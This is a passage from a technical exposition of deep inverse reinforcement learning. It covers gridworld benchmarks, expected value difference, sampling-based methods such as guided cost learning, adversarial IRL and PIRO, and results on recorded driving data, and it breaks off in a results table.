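The gradients for u₂ and b are also +0.018, but the one for b is misleading. In (0, 1) and (1, 0) the unit is exactly at its bend, where software normally uses a slope of 0. The gradient therefore omits an effect of raising b, which would switch the unit on in both states and lower the rewards of the states the expert favours. If the second step updates u₁, u₂ and b as well as the output weights, the mean log-likelihood reaches −1.351, compared with −1.350 when only the output weights are updated. In the third iteration the unit is active in both states, and the gradient for b is −0.043, which corrects the mistake.

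## Gridworld tests of nonlinear rewards

The four-route example was small enough to check every reward by hand. On larger maps, researchers usually plan with the learned reward and measure how well the resulting behaviour does under the true reward. This requires knowing the true reward, so Wulfmeier and colleagues first tested their networks on Objectworld and Binaryworld, two artificial grids where simple rules define the reward.

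### Expected value difference and transfer

The expected value difference (EVD) is

EVD = E[Σ_t γ^t r(s_t) | π*] − E[Σ_t γ^t r(s_t) | π̂]

where r is the true reward, π* is the optimal policy for it and π̂ is the optimal policy for the learned reward. Both policies come from ordinary planning with a hard maximum. EVD is never negative, and it is zero when acting on the learned reward costs nothing.

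To compute the EVD for the four routes, suppose the true reward is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 for a state with exactly one feature and 0 for the others. The linear model gives all four states the same reward, so an agent that breaks ties at random collects 0.69 on average, which leaves an EVD of 0.69. After one training step, the network ranks the state with both features last and the other three still tie, so the EVD is 0.46. After two steps, the states with one feature are ahead by 0.036 and the EVD is zero, although this gap is less than 3% of the true one and the log-likelihood is still far from its optimum. A low EVD therefore means that the learned reward ranks policies well, but the reward values can still be far off.

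Rusu and colleagues also evaluate the soft-optimal policy for each learned reward. If this policy is still compared with the best possible return, the difference can't reach zero even with the true reward. On the four routes, the soft-optimal policy would pick a worthless state 20% of the time and lose 0.28.

EVD also depends on the reward scale and the discount factor γ. With rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible EVD is 2/(1 − γ), which is 20 at γ = 0.9 and 200 at γ = 0.99. Values from different papers are therefore comparable only if the set-ups match.

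A low EVD on the training map is weak evidence that a method has found the rule behind the rewards, because a table with a separate reward for every state could achieve it too. The table would fail a transfer test, in which the researcher generates a new map by the same rules, computes its features, runs the trained network on them without further demonstrations, and measures the EVD there.

### The 2015 set-up

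Both grids have 32×32 cells, and the agent can step in any of four directions or stay in place. The reward network had two hidden layers of rectified linear units and took only one cell's features as input at a time. Wulfmeier and colleagues trained it with AdaGrad and compared it with linear maximum-entropy IRL, with GPIRL, which infers rewards from similar stored states, and with BNP-FIRL, which builds logical conjunctions of features. Wulfmeier's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Supervision for Robot Learning via Imitation, Simulation, and Adaptation* (2018), presents the same experiments. The number of demonstrations is typically below 100, which Wulfmeier acknowledges is challenging for deep networks.

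The expert in the demonstrations chose 30% of its actions at random from all five and otherwise took the best one, so it took the best action 76% of the time and each of the others 6%. A soft-optimal policy can match these frequencies only if the best action's Q value is 2.54 above every other action's in every state. Real Q values vary more than that, so under the model, mistakes that lose little reward are more common than mistakes that lose a lot, whereas this expert makes both equally often. The mismatch is fairly mild, and a person's mistakes could fit the model much less well.

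Later papers usually put the randomness in the environment. For example, *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a version of Binaryworld in which each action has a 30% chance of moving the agent in a different random direction. It also extends both grids to experts with several different aims, with six reward functions for Objectworld. Random transitions change the learning problem because, unlike random choices on a deterministic grid, they make the min-max loss depend on the expert's luck.

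### Objectworld

Objectworld, which Levine and colleagues introduced with GPIRL, has coloured objects scattered over the grid at random. The reward of a cell is

- +1 if it is within 3 cells of an object of colour 1 and within 2 cells of an object of colour 2
- −1 if it is within 3 cells of colour 1 only
- 0 otherwise.

Wulfmeier and colleagues used two sets of features. The continuous features are the distances from a cell to the nearest object of each colour. The discrete features are binary and indicate whether an object of a given colour is closer than 1 cell, 2 cells and so on up to 32, which makes 64 features for two colours. Many versions of the test also give each object an inner colour that doesn't affect the reward, to see whether a method can ignore it.

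A linear reward fails even when the discrete features include exactly the right thresholds, because the effect of colour 2 depends on whether colour 1 is near. More demonstrations don't help, as Wulfmeier also reports in the thesis.

A small network can represent the reward exactly, even from the continuous features. Let d₁ and d₂ be the straight-line distances to the nearest objects of the two colours, and take two units in each hidden layer:

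p = max(0, 7(d₁ − 3)), q = max(0, 5(d₂ − 2))

h₁ = max(0, 1 − p), h₂ = max(0, 1 − p − q)

r = −h₁ + 2h₂

If colour 1 is within 3 cells, p is 0. The next possible distance on a grid is √10 ≈ 3.16, which makes p larger than 1, so h₁ is 1 near colour 1 and 0 elsewhere. Similarly, h₂ is 1 only near both colours. The first layer locates the two thresholds and the second combines them. The weights of 7 and 5 are fairly large because the reward jumps between neighbouring distances, and weight decay shrinks them when there are few demonstrations.

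The network reached an EVD as low as GPIRL's but needed somewhat more demonstrations, both on the training maps and in the transfer tests, with either set of features. Wulfmeier and colleagues plotted EVD for 4 to 64 demonstrations with the continuous features and 4 to 128 with the discrete ones. They did not tabulate the values, so the main result is which curve drops sooner. They also did not plot BNP-FIRL on this grid. The thesis instead cites Choi and Kim, who invented BNP-FIRL, for the finding that it performs about as well as GPIRL.

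GPIRL's advantage with few demonstrations probably comes from its assumption that cells with similar features have similar rewards. This is mostly true here, because cells at similar distances from the two colours nearly always have the same reward. The network has to learn this relationship from the data.

### Binaryworld

Wulfmeier and colleagues designed Binaryworld to break that assumption. Each cell is randomly coloured red or blue, and its nine features are the colours of the cells in the 3×3 block centred on it. Its reward is positive if exactly four of those cells are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise.

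We can prove that no linear reward fits. Let x_i be 1 if cell i of the block is blue and 0 if it is red, so that a linear reward is

r = b + Σ_i w_i x_i

Start with an all-red block and turn its cells blue one at a time. Turning cell i blue adds w_i. If we average over every possible order of the nine cells, each is equally likely to come next, so every step adds the same amount, the mean of the nine weights. The average reward for c blue cells is therefore

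b + c · (w₁ + … + w₉)/9

which is a straight line in c. The true reward goes from 0 at three blue cells up to its positive value at four, down to its negative value at five and back to 0 at six. No straight line does this.

The best straight line also fits the reward poorly. If the two rewards are +1 and −1 and all 512 colour patterns are equally common, the least-squares line falls by 0.11 for each extra blue cell and accounts for only 5.5% of the variance in the reward. Its highest value, 0.49, is at zero blue cells, so an agent following it would head for solid red areas, where the true reward is 0.

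GPIRL can represent the reward, but it has to learn it almost pattern by pattern. For example, a block with four blue cells has a reward of +1, and nine blocks differ from it in one cell. Five of these have five blue cells and a reward of −1, and the other four have three blue cells and a reward of 0. None has the same reward as the original block, and their average is −0.56. The average is +0.56 among the 36 blocks that differ in two cells and −0.48 among the 84 that differ in three. A similarity function that declines gradually with distance combines these groups, so their rewards largely cancel. Whether the number of blue cells is even or odd accounts for 49% of the variance in the reward, and changing any single cell switches that number between even and odd.

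After 128 demonstrations, GPIRL assigned correct rewards to some patterns that appeared in them but inaccurate rewards to patterns that did not. The thesis describes the resulting reward map as too smooth overall. The neural network reconstructed the map with high accuracy and reached a low expected value difference (EVD) with fewer demonstrations than GPIRL, both in training and in transfer. A unit that adds up the blue cells works equally well on patterns that never appeared in the demonstrations. BNP-FIRL did badly, as we would expect, because it needs hundreds of conjunctions to represent a count of four blue cells.

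In their first version, Wulfmeier and colleagues already tested both grids and found the same ranking of methods. They described the network as significantly better than the state of the art on Binaryworld. The thesis instead emphasizes that the network learns the interactions between features "more quickly" and that GPIRL needs more samples. This claim is safer, because a Gaussian process with enough stored patterns could eventually learn all 512.

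When demonstrations are scarce, GPIRL therefore does better than the network on the grid where similar features go with similar rewards, but worse on Binaryworld, where they don't. Binaryworld is close to the worst case for GPIRL, and its designers chose it to show that weakness, so it isn't evidence of how often real tasks have rewards like this.

### Learning from raw inputs

The tests so far used precomputed distances or neighbouring colours as input features. Wulfmeier and colleagues also ran tests on both grids without these precomputed features, using the five-layer network with 3×3 filters in its first two layers.

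The thesis specifies width-one filters for the later layers, so each cell's reward can depend only on a 5×5 block. In Objectworld, an object of colour 1 affects a cell's reward if it is within a straight-line distance of 3, which gives 29 possible positions. The block covers all of these except the four that are exactly three cells away along a row or column. It also covers every position where an object of colour 2 affects the reward, so the network could get most of the map right.

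With few demonstrations, the raw-input network did worse than the network with designed features on both grids. The difference shrank quickly as the number of demonstrations increased, up to 128. Each 3×3 filter has nine weights per input channel, compared with one for a width-one filter, and the network has to learn from the demonstrations which of them matter.

Learned features could not have outperformed the designed ones here, because the true reward is a function of the designed features and the raw map adds no information about it. With camera images or laser scans, designed features usually discard information, which the thesis gives as the main reason to learn features instead. The gridworld tests show that spatial features can be learned through the visitation difference, but they can't measure the benefit of doing so.

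### A deeper Gaussian process

GPIRL fails on Binaryworld because it measures similarity on the original features. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) keeps the Gaussian process but adds a layer. One set of Gaussian processes maps the nine colours to learned features, and a second maps those features to the reward. Training fits both layers together under the maximum-entropy likelihood. If the first layer places all the patterns with four blue cells close together, the second layer's assumption that similar inputs have similar rewards holds.

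When Jin and colleagues plotted the Binaryworld patterns by their original features, the different rewards were thoroughly mixed. When they plotted the patterns by the learned features, the rewards formed separate clusters. GPIRL and its deep version both performed satisfactorily on the training map, but the deep version transferred significantly better.

A method that memorises patterns can do well on the map where it trained but worse on a new one. A random 32×32 map contains roughly 85% of the 512 patterns, so about 15% of the cells on a new map have a pattern that the first map lacked, and even more have a pattern that the demonstrations never reached.

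On Objectworld, the deep Gaussian process had a lower EVD than GPIRL in both training and transfer. It also came closest to the optimal policy on a simulated three-lane highway, where the reward depends jointly on the car's speed and its distance from the police. But Jin and colleagues did not compare it with a reward network, although they took Binaryworld from the paper that introduced one. Their Objectworld uses a radius of 1 cell instead of 2 for one of the colours, so we can't compare its curves with the 2015 ones. Their results still show that GPIRL's problem was its fixed measure of similarity, not Gaussian processes in general.

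The deep version also reduces the computation from order n³ to order nK² by summarising the n states with K representative points, where K is much smaller than n.

### Faster training at the price of more demonstrations

Planning with a new reward at every iteration takes up much of the computing time. Sharma, Kitani and Groeger (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities*, avoid most of it with a technique from econometrics. They call the method CCP-IRL. It starts by counting how often the expert took each action in each state, which gives an estimate σ(a | s) of the expert's policy. If that policy is soft-optimal, the soft values satisfy

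V(s) = Σ_a σ(a | s) [r(s, a) − log σ(a | s) + γ E[V(s′)]]

(Sharma and colleagues' version has an extra constant, which doesn't affect the choice of action.) Unlike the log-sum-exp, this is linear in V. The solution is a fixed matrix multiplied by a vector that contains the rewards. The matrix depends only on σ and the transition probabilities, so a program can compute it once and reuse it whenever the network's rewards change. It still has to count the model's visits at each iteration. (The printed algorithm then subtracts the visitation difference from the weights, which would move them the wrong way.)

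The formula is exact only when σ is soft-optimal for the current reward. On the commute map, the driver chose the north bridge three times as often as the south bridge, although the two are equal under the mileage rewards. With the fitted weights, the formula gives Elm Street a value of −0.54, but the correct soft value is −0.41.

The estimate of σ is unreliable when there are few demonstrations. A state that the expert visited once gets a probability of 1 for the action she took and 0 for all others, and an unvisited state gets no estimate. On a 16×16 Objectworld with two colours, deep maximum-entropy IRL matched the expert after about 20 demonstrations, while CCP-IRL with a similar two-layer network needed about 40. Both methods did poorly with only a few demonstrations.

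In return, training was four to six times as fast. The table gives the time in seconds for the same number of iterations:

| Objectworld | Deep maximum entropy | CCP-IRL with a network | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16, 2 colours | 1,623 | 296 | 5.5 |
| 32×32, 2 colours | 9,116 | 1,580 | 5.8 |
| 16×16, 8 colours | 2,535 | 546 | 4.6 |
| 32×32, 8 colours | 19,446 | 4,799 | 4.1 |

On simpler grids with linear rewards, CCP-IRL was two to five times as fast as the ordinary method. As Sharma and colleagues raised the discount factor, the ordinary method's planning time rose almost exponentially, while CCP-IRL's hardly changed. CCP-IRL looks worthwhile when demonstrations are plentiful and planning is slow, but if demonstrations are expensive, waiting a few hours is probably better than collecting twice as many.

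Kalweit, Werling and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*, solve for the reward directly. They assume that the expert follows the older model, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp Q*. This gives a set of linear equations for the rewards of the actions in each state. If every episode ends and no state can be revisited, one backward pass through the states is enough to solve them. They report speedups of up to several orders of magnitude over linear and deep maximum-entropy IRL on Objectworld.

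The comparison is not quite equal, because the basic version of their method learns a separate reward for every action in every state. This makes it flexible enough to fit almost any policy, but it provides no rewards for a new map. The equations also leave the reward ambiguous, since adding the same constant to every action's reward in a state still satisfies them. Without further assumptions, the method therefore recovers one of many rewards that fit, though Kalweit and colleagues write that it can recover the true one.

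### Reruns with the network as a baseline

Some later papers use the deep maximum-entropy method mainly as a baseline. *CWAE-IRL* (2019) shows the rewards that several methods learned on a 10×10 Objectworld and reports that its own method recovers the original reward, while deep maximum-entropy IRL overestimates it in various places. The comparison relies on pictures of one small grid and on unmodified third-party code. Overestimation is also hard to interpret, because a reward that is too high by the same constant everywhere still produces the right behaviour in a task that never ends. An EVD would have shown whether the errors mattered.

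A more careful comparison, by Rusu and colleagues in October 2026, found that hyperbolic rewards beat a reward network on Objectworld. They scattered 50 objects over a 32×32 grid and tested each learned reward on four new layouts with the same number of objects. The version with the stronger curvature (−4) did best as demonstrations increased, under both the optimal and the soft-optimal policy.

They also varied the number of objects from 8 to 50, and the hyperbolic rewards did better on the denser grids. Density considerably affects how hard the test is. With two colours, about one cell in eight has a reward of +1 when there are 50 objects, but only about one in 200 when there are 8. On the sparse grid, nearly 90% of cells have a reward of 0, and the combination of colours that a linear reward cannot represent rarely occurs. A single Objectworld result is therefore hard to interpret without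 the number of objects.

This result suggests that a general-purpose network is not the best choice when a much simpler function suits the reward. The earlier finding that networks can learn Objectworld still holds, because Wulfmeier and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues both brought the network's EVD close to zero on their versions. Rusu and colleagues did not test Binaryworld, where their reward would probably do poorly because it falls steadily with distance from a single point. Every pattern with four blue cells would have to be closer to that point than any pattern with three or five. If the distance depends only on the number of blue cells, the reward can at best rank counts by how close they are to about four, which puts five blue cells well above none.

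### What made the grids easier

The algorithm had the exact transition probabilities in all of the model-based tests. In practice, researchers often have to estimate them, and a reward network can then learn rewards that compensate for the errors. If the transition model wrongly treats a closed street as open, the network can fit the lack of traffic there by giving the street a low reward. The transfer maps don't test for this because they change the layout but keep the transition rules.

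The designed features also determined each cell's reward by construction, so two cells with the same features always had the same reward, unlike the two bridges on the commute map. A program that planned with the true reward generated the demonstrations, so they were all based on one fixed reward. Wulfmeier calls the gridworlds "only a limited evaluation" because the rewards were written by hand and the demonstrations were generated by computer.

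EVD cannot be computed for a human expert because nobody can write down the expert's true reward. Sharma and colleagues also measured the negative log-likelihood of test trajectories, which requires only the recorded actions and the model's probabilities for them.

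## Estimating the gradient when the states are too many to list

The 2015 algorithm updates the value of every state in every planning round, which is easy on a grid of 1,024 cells. A robot arm's state varies continuously, so listing its states requires dividing each dimension into intervals. Rawat and Rust explain that N intervals in each of d dimensions produce N^d states. One of the robot tasks below, putting a plate in a dish rack, has 32 dimensions, so ten intervals per dimension would give 10³² states. Exact planning also needs transition probabilities, which nobody has for a plate scraping against a rack.

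Fortunately, the gradient doesn't need the visits to each state separately, only an expectation over trajectories of the soft-optimal policy:

Σ_s μ_θ(s) ∂r_θ(s)/∂θ = E[Σ_t ∂r_θ(s_t)/∂θ]

If we could sample trajectories from the soft-optimal policy, we could average over them just as we average over the demonstrations. But finding that policy means solving the planning problem we wanted to avoid. Researchers therefore sample from another policy and either correct for the difference between the two policies or try to keep it small.

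### Guided cost learning and importance weights

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, correct for the difference with importance weights. Let R(τ) be the total reward of a trajectory τ. Under the trajectory formula, the loss is log Z minus the average R of the demonstrations, where Z adds up exp R over all possible trajectories. With M trajectories sampled from a distribution q, the estimate is

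Z ≈ (1/M) Σ_j w_j, with w_j = exp(R(τ_j)) / q(τ_j)

and the direction that reduces the loss is

(1/N) Σ_i ∂R(τ_i)/∂θ − Σ_j (w_j / Σ_k w_k) ∂R(τ_j)/∂θ

where i runs over the N demonstrations and j over the samples. A trajectory that has a high reward but rarely occurs under q gets a large weight, to make up for similar trajectories missing from the sample. The estimate approaches the right answer as M grows, at least for deterministic transitions, where the trajectory formula is correct.

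With few samples it can be far off. Take the commute map with its fitted rewards, 0 for the motorway and −1.10 for each bridge route, and suppose q takes the motorway only 2% of the time and each bridge 49%. A motorway trip then has a weight of 1/0.02 = 50 and a bridge trip a weight of 0.33/0.49 = 0.68. The rewards already fit, so the true gradient is zero. The table shows what a batch of 50 trips would give instead:

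| Motorway trips in the batch | Probability | Estimated motorway share | Gradient for the motorway weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0% | +3.6 |
| 1 | 37% | 60% | 0 |
| 2 | 19% | 75% | −0.9 |

Even when the estimate is right, a single trip carries 60% of the total weight. Longer trajectories make this worse because the ratios at each step multiply. The robot runs last 100 time steps. If the log ratio varied independently at each step with a standard deviation of 0.3, its standard deviation over the whole run would be 3, and a trajectory one standard deviation above the mean would weigh about 20 times as much as one at the mean.

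The weights are all equal if q is proportional to exp R, so Finn and colleagues train q towards that distribution while they train the reward. Each iteration runs the current controller on the robot, adds the new trajectories to the earlier ones, updates the reward network, and then updates the controller to increase the new reward plus entropy. To update the controller, they fit linear models of the robot's motion around its recent trajectories and limit how much the controller can change at each step. Since the samples come from many successive controllers, the q in the weights is the average of those controllers' distributions.

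Finn and colleagues also had to add demonstrations to the sampled trajectories. Otherwise, training can raise the reward of a demonstration that resembles none of the samples, which lowers the loss without raising the estimate of log Z. The loss then has no lower bound, and they report that it frequently diverged in practice. If the demonstration is in the sample, raising its reward also raises the estimate. Computing its weight requires the probability that the expert would produce it, which is unknown, so they fit a normal distribution to the demonstrations.

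In a simulation where the true trajectory distribution was known, this approximation reduced accuracy only slightly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution, summed over 100 time steps, was 273 with the fitted probabilities and 231 with the true ones. Dropping the weights, as some earlier researchers had suggested, gave roughly the right average trajectory but far too much variation around it.

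The main tests used a PR2, a two-armed research robot. People guided its arm through 20 demonstrations of placing a plate in a rack and 30 of pouring almonds into a cup. The comparison method, relative entropy IRL, also uses importance weights but keeps q fixed. For pouring, the score is the percentage of 15 almonds that landed in the cup, averaged over two cup positions.

| Task and reward | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning | New controller trained on the learned reward |
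|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, no hidden layers | 0% | 0% | not tested |

Adapting the samples and using hidden layers both clearly mattered. The last column is a better test of the reward itself, because it removes the controller learned alongside the reward. Without that controller, most of the success at pouring disappeared. Finn and colleagues say that on complex tasks the learned reward tends to explain the demonstrations only locally, and they suggest keeping the controller and discarding the reward. That is a reasonable way to train a robot, but it gives up the transferable task description that motivated IRL.

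### Adversarial IRL

Weights on whole trajectories are the main source of noise in guided cost learning. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare single actions instead. They train a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability D that a state and action came from the expert and not from the current policy π. It has a fixed form,

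D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s))

where f is the function to be learned. The logit of D, meaning log D − log(1 − D), is therefore f(s, a) − log π(a | s). Training alternates between running π, fitting f by logistic regression, and improving π with the logit as its reward. Along a trajectory, the expected sum of the logits is the expected total of f plus the policy's entropy, so π moves towards the soft-optimal policy for f.

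To compare this with the 2015 gradient, write μ_D(s, a) and μ_π(s, a) for the expected number of times that the expert and the current policy take action a in state s. Logistic regression moves f(s, a) in the direction

μ_D(s, a) (1 − D(s, a)) − μ_π(s, a) D(s, a)

If f = log π, then D is 1/2 everywhere and this is half of μ_D − μ_π. As we saw in the comparison with behavioural cloning, π is soft-optimal for the reward log π, so the current policy's visits are the model's visits and the update is half the usual gradient.

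Fu and colleagues state the condition as π being optimal for the current reward, which isn't quite enough. On the commute map with its fitted rewards, both actions at home have a reward of 0, while their log-probabilities under the soft-optimal policy are −0.51 and −0.92. D is therefore not 1/2, although the policy is optimal. What is missing is the soft value. The full version of the method supplies it by splitting f into two functions,

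f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

where g is the reward. (The main purpose of h is to separate the reward from potential shaping.) When transitions are deterministic, π is soft-optimal for g and h equals the soft value, f is Q − V = log π, and the update for g is again half the usual one.

Now suppose the policy lags behind. Let the expert take the motorway 60% of the time and each bridge 20%, and let f already equal the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. The current policy takes the motorway 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly between the bridges. At home, D is 0.4 for the motorway and 0.8 for Elm Street, and both updates are zero:

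0.6 × 0.6 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0

0.4 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0

The log π term has corrected for the policy's wrong choice at home. At Elm Street the policy chooses correctly but arrives only a quarter as often as the expert, and the update for each bridge is

0.2 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 0.5 = +0.075

The discriminator corrects for errors in the policy's action probabilities in a state, but not for errors in how often the policy visits that state. If we trained the discriminator to convergence against this policy, f would rise by log 4 ≈ 1.39 for both bridges, and would have to fall again once the policy's visit frequencies matched those in the demonstrations.

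Fu and colleagues describe a related problem. The reward at the end of training explains the expert's behaviour relative to recent policies, so it may no longer penalise mistakes that only earlier policies made. A policy trained from scratch will make those mistakes. They therefore include samples from the previous 20 iterations when they train the discriminator, which they say reduces the problem somewhat.

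The imitation experiments used simulated control tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task. The main comparison was with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), whose discriminator has no special form and provides no usable reward.

| Task | Whole-trajectory discriminator | GAIL | Adversarial IRL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −262 | −226 | −205 | −180 |
| Ant | 461 | 1,359 | 1,239 | 1,538 |
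| Swimmer | −11 | 140 | 139 | 141 |
| Half-Cheetah | −671 | 1,643 | 1,840 | 1,811 |

The first column shows an adversarial version of guided cost learning that classifies complete trajectories. It failed on all but the simplest task, which supports classifying single actions instead. Adversarial IRL roughly matched GAIL and also produced a reward. But for the continuous tasks, Fu and colleagues used a linear function for g and a network with hidden layers only for h, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the method trains a neural reward.

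### Improving the policy a little at a time

Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, use neither weights nor a discriminator. They sample from the current policy as if it were already soft-optimal, and change the reward slowly enough for the policy to keep up. Each iteration of their method, ML-IRL, has three steps:

1. Compute the soft Q values of the current policy under the current reward, and make the new policy proportional to exp Q.
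2. Take one demonstration and sample one trajectory from the new policy.
3. Add up ∂r/∂θ along each, with discounting, and move the weights along the difference.

Econometricians had already rearranged their loops in a similar way. Rawat and Rust describe a 2002 method by Aguirregabiria and Mira that alternates between maximising the likelihood and running a single round of policy improvement. If it converges, it gives the same estimate as solving the model fully each time.

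In ML-IRL, the current policy's visits replace μ_θ. The resulting error is a bias, so sampling more trajectories would not remove it. Zeng and colleagues show that the largest error in the soft Q values, e_k, satisfies

e_k ≤ γ e_{k−1} + 2L ‖θ_k − θ_{k−1}‖

where L limits how fast the soft Q values can change with the weights. One round of policy improvement shrinks the old error by a factor of γ, and the latest reward update adds a new one. If no update moves the weights by more than d, the error settles at or below 2Ld/(1 − γ), which is 200Ld for γ = 0.99. Small steps keep the bias down but slow the reward's progress.

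For K iterations, a step size proportional to 1/√K balances the two. The average squared length of the gradient is then of order 1/√K, so halving the typical length can take 16 times as many iterations. The method converges to a point where the gradient is zero, which is a global optimum for linear rewards but not necessarily for networks. The proof assumes exact soft Q values and a reward that is smooth in its weights, which excludes networks with rectified linear units. The experiments replace the exact first step with a few updates of soft actor-critic, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm.

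Zeng and colleagues tested ML-IRL on five robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with one demonstration each. They tried one reward that depends on the state alone and another that also depends on the action. The better of the two reached 84% to 101% of the expert's score across the robots, while behavioural cloning never got above 13%. The lead over f-IRL, an earlier method that alternates in the same way but has no convergence proof, was only 1% to 9%. They also used a reward learned on one simulated ant to train a policy on an ant with disabled legs. The policy scored 188, compared with 156 for f-IRL and 320 for the true reward. The scores improved only modestly, so ML-IRL's main contribution is the convergence analysis.

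### Trust regions for the reward

A small step size keeps the policy close to optimal on average, but any single reward update can still make the fit worse. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) try to rule this out in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*. Their objective is the expert's expected reward minus V(s_0), which is the min-max loss with its sign changed. They call this objective the likelihood, which is correct for the expert's true distribution of trajectories.

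Suppose π_old is soft-optimal for the current reward. Keep it fixed, and replace V(s_0) with the reward plus entropy that π_old collects under a new reward. This surrogate has the right value and gradient at the current reward, for the same reason that let us keep the planner out of backpropagation. Away from the current reward, π_old is no longer the best policy, so the surrogate overstates the objective. Chen and colleagues prove that

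objective(new reward) ≥ surrogate(new reward) − Cε

where ε is the largest change in the reward of any state and action, and C is a constant. The right-hand side equals the objective at the current reward, so a new reward that maximises it can't lower the objective. Repeating this with exact policy optimisation gives a sequence of rewards under which the likelihood never falls. Chen and colleagues present this as the first formal stability guarantee in IRL.

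The guarantee that the likelihood never falls is of no practical use with their value of C, because the reward never changes. C grows with 1/(1 − γ)⁴, and is about 374,000 with five actions, γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1. The surrogate is linear in the reward, and the discounted visits of the expert and of π_old each add up to 1/(1 − γ), so changing the reward by at most ε can raise the surrogate by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 20ε in this example. C is larger than 2/(1 − γ) for every γ and any number of actions, so the penalty for changing the reward always outweighs the gain, and the best choice is to leave the reward as it is.

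Chen and colleagues acknowledge that C is often too large and the procedure may stall, but they treat stalling as a special case. A penalty proportional to ε² would be more promising, because the surrogate's error also shrinks with the square of the change, as it did in the earlier check on the north bridge.

The practical algorithm, PIRO, replaces C with an adjustable coefficient. It measures the change in reward as the root of the summed squared differences over sampled states and actions, then raises the coefficient for the next update if the change is above a target range and lowers it if the change is below. Between reward updates, soft actor-critic improves the policy for several rounds. With the coefficient at zero and one policy step per reward step, PIRO reduces to the same alternating scheme as ML-IRL. The monotonic guarantee doesn't apply to PIRO, so the support for it is empirical.

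Chen and colleagues tested it on the same five robots, on a simulated ant that has to find its way through mazes, and on a robot hand that manipulates a pen. Each task had one demonstration, except for the pen, which had ten. The scores are averages of five runs:

| Task | Expert | PIRO | ML-IRL | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 5,967 | 5,383 | 3,590 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 5,955 | 5,573 | 1,848 |
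| Walker | 5,525 | 5,644 | 4,795 | 4,158 |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 3,362 | 3,316 | 3,536 |
| Half-Cheetah | 12,266 | 12,587 | 11,873 | 9,645 |
| Ant, U-shaped maze | 35.6 | 25.7 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Ant, medium maze | 26.9 | 9.4 | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| Ant, large maze | 11.5 | 8.8 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| Pen | 1,063 | 254 | −251 | 44 |

On the first five tasks, PIRO beat ML-IRL by 1% to 18%. Its advantage was much larger in the mazes and with the pen, but it still scored well below the expert there. The last column calls for some caution because none of the other methods exceeded 3,590 on the ant, whereas Zeng and colleagues had measured 4,572 for f-IRL. Chen and colleagues gave every method the same batch size and number of training steps, which may not have suited some of them.

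These scores also measure the policy that developed alongside the reward, which can be misleading, as the pouring robot showed. Chen and colleagues did compare a learned reward directly with the true one, and the two maps looked very similar, but they used a 7×7 grid, which has only 49 states and doesn't need sampling.

### What the sampled methods give up

All four methods still train a reward function by backpropagating a difference between two expectations, one over the demonstrations and one over a model of the expert. They don't need transition probabilities, because a robot or simulator produces the trajectories, but they do need access to it throughout training. Guided cost learning took 90 runs on the real robot to learn the plate task, and Zeng et al. and Chen et al. both list their methods' reliance on fresh trajectories as a limitation. On a road map, where the transitions are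 known, it can make more sense to keep the planner and limit how many steps ahead it plans in full, as the Google Maps researchers did.

Sampling also makes failures harder to diagnose. With exact planning, the visitation difference of ±0.1 that remained at the commute map's two bridges pointed to a missing feature. With a sampled method, the same difference could also mean that the policy isn't yet fully trained on the current reward, or that one heavily weighted trajectory has distorted the estimate.

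## Results on recorded driving, routes and other expert behaviour

Field studies have no true reward to compare against, so they test how well the trained model predicts recorded behaviour held out from training. The usual measures are the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the held-out actions and the similarity between the model's routes and the recorded ones.

### What held-out behaviour can test

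Good predictions are evidence for the model's policy, but not necessarily for its reward. On the commute map, weights of 0 per motorway mile and −0.27 per local mile fit the driver's trips exactly as well as +0.13 and −0.08. No number of further trips on the same map could separate them. If a diversion doubled the motorway route to 12 miles, the first pair would still give the motorway 60% of trips, but the second would raise its share to 76% because it rewards extra motorway miles.

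Prediction alone doesn't show that a reward is needed either. Behavioural cloning would copy the driver's split of six, three and one, and if she kept to that split, the clone would predict her next trips better than the mileage rewards, which treat the two bridges alike. To show that the reward helps, a study has to compare it with a cloned policy that has the same inputs and demonstrations, preferably where copying is not enough, such as on a changed map. Neither the urban driving studies nor the Google Maps study makes this comparison.

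### Driving through Milton Keynes

For *Watch This*, Wulfmeier and colleagues recorded 13 people driving a modified golf cart on the footpaths and cycle lanes of Milton Keynes, England, over a year. They cut more than 120 km of driving into over 25,000 clips, each about 15 m long.

A convolutional network computed a reward map from a 25 m square map of the surroundings, divided into 25 cm cells. Two lidars, which measure distances with laser pulses, supplied the data for the input map. Each cell held the average height of the laser points in it, the variance of their heights, and whether the lidars had observed the cell.

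Laser points thin out with distance, so the same kerb looks different from 3 m and from 12 m. One version of the network therefore used max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block of cells. This makes the network less sensitive to exact positions but also discards information about where things are. A multi-scale version combined the outputs of two branches, one with pooling and one without.

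The baseline was a hand-made cost map that the team's vehicles already used. It marks cells with a large height variance as obstacles, widens each obstacle to allow for the vehicle's size, and treats unseen ground as impassable.

| Cost map | NLL per clip | Distance from recorded path | Drivable clips rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 78.1 | 0.284 | 44% |
| Standard network | 69.4 | 0.221 | 47% |
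| Pooling network | 69.7 | 0.230 | 100% |
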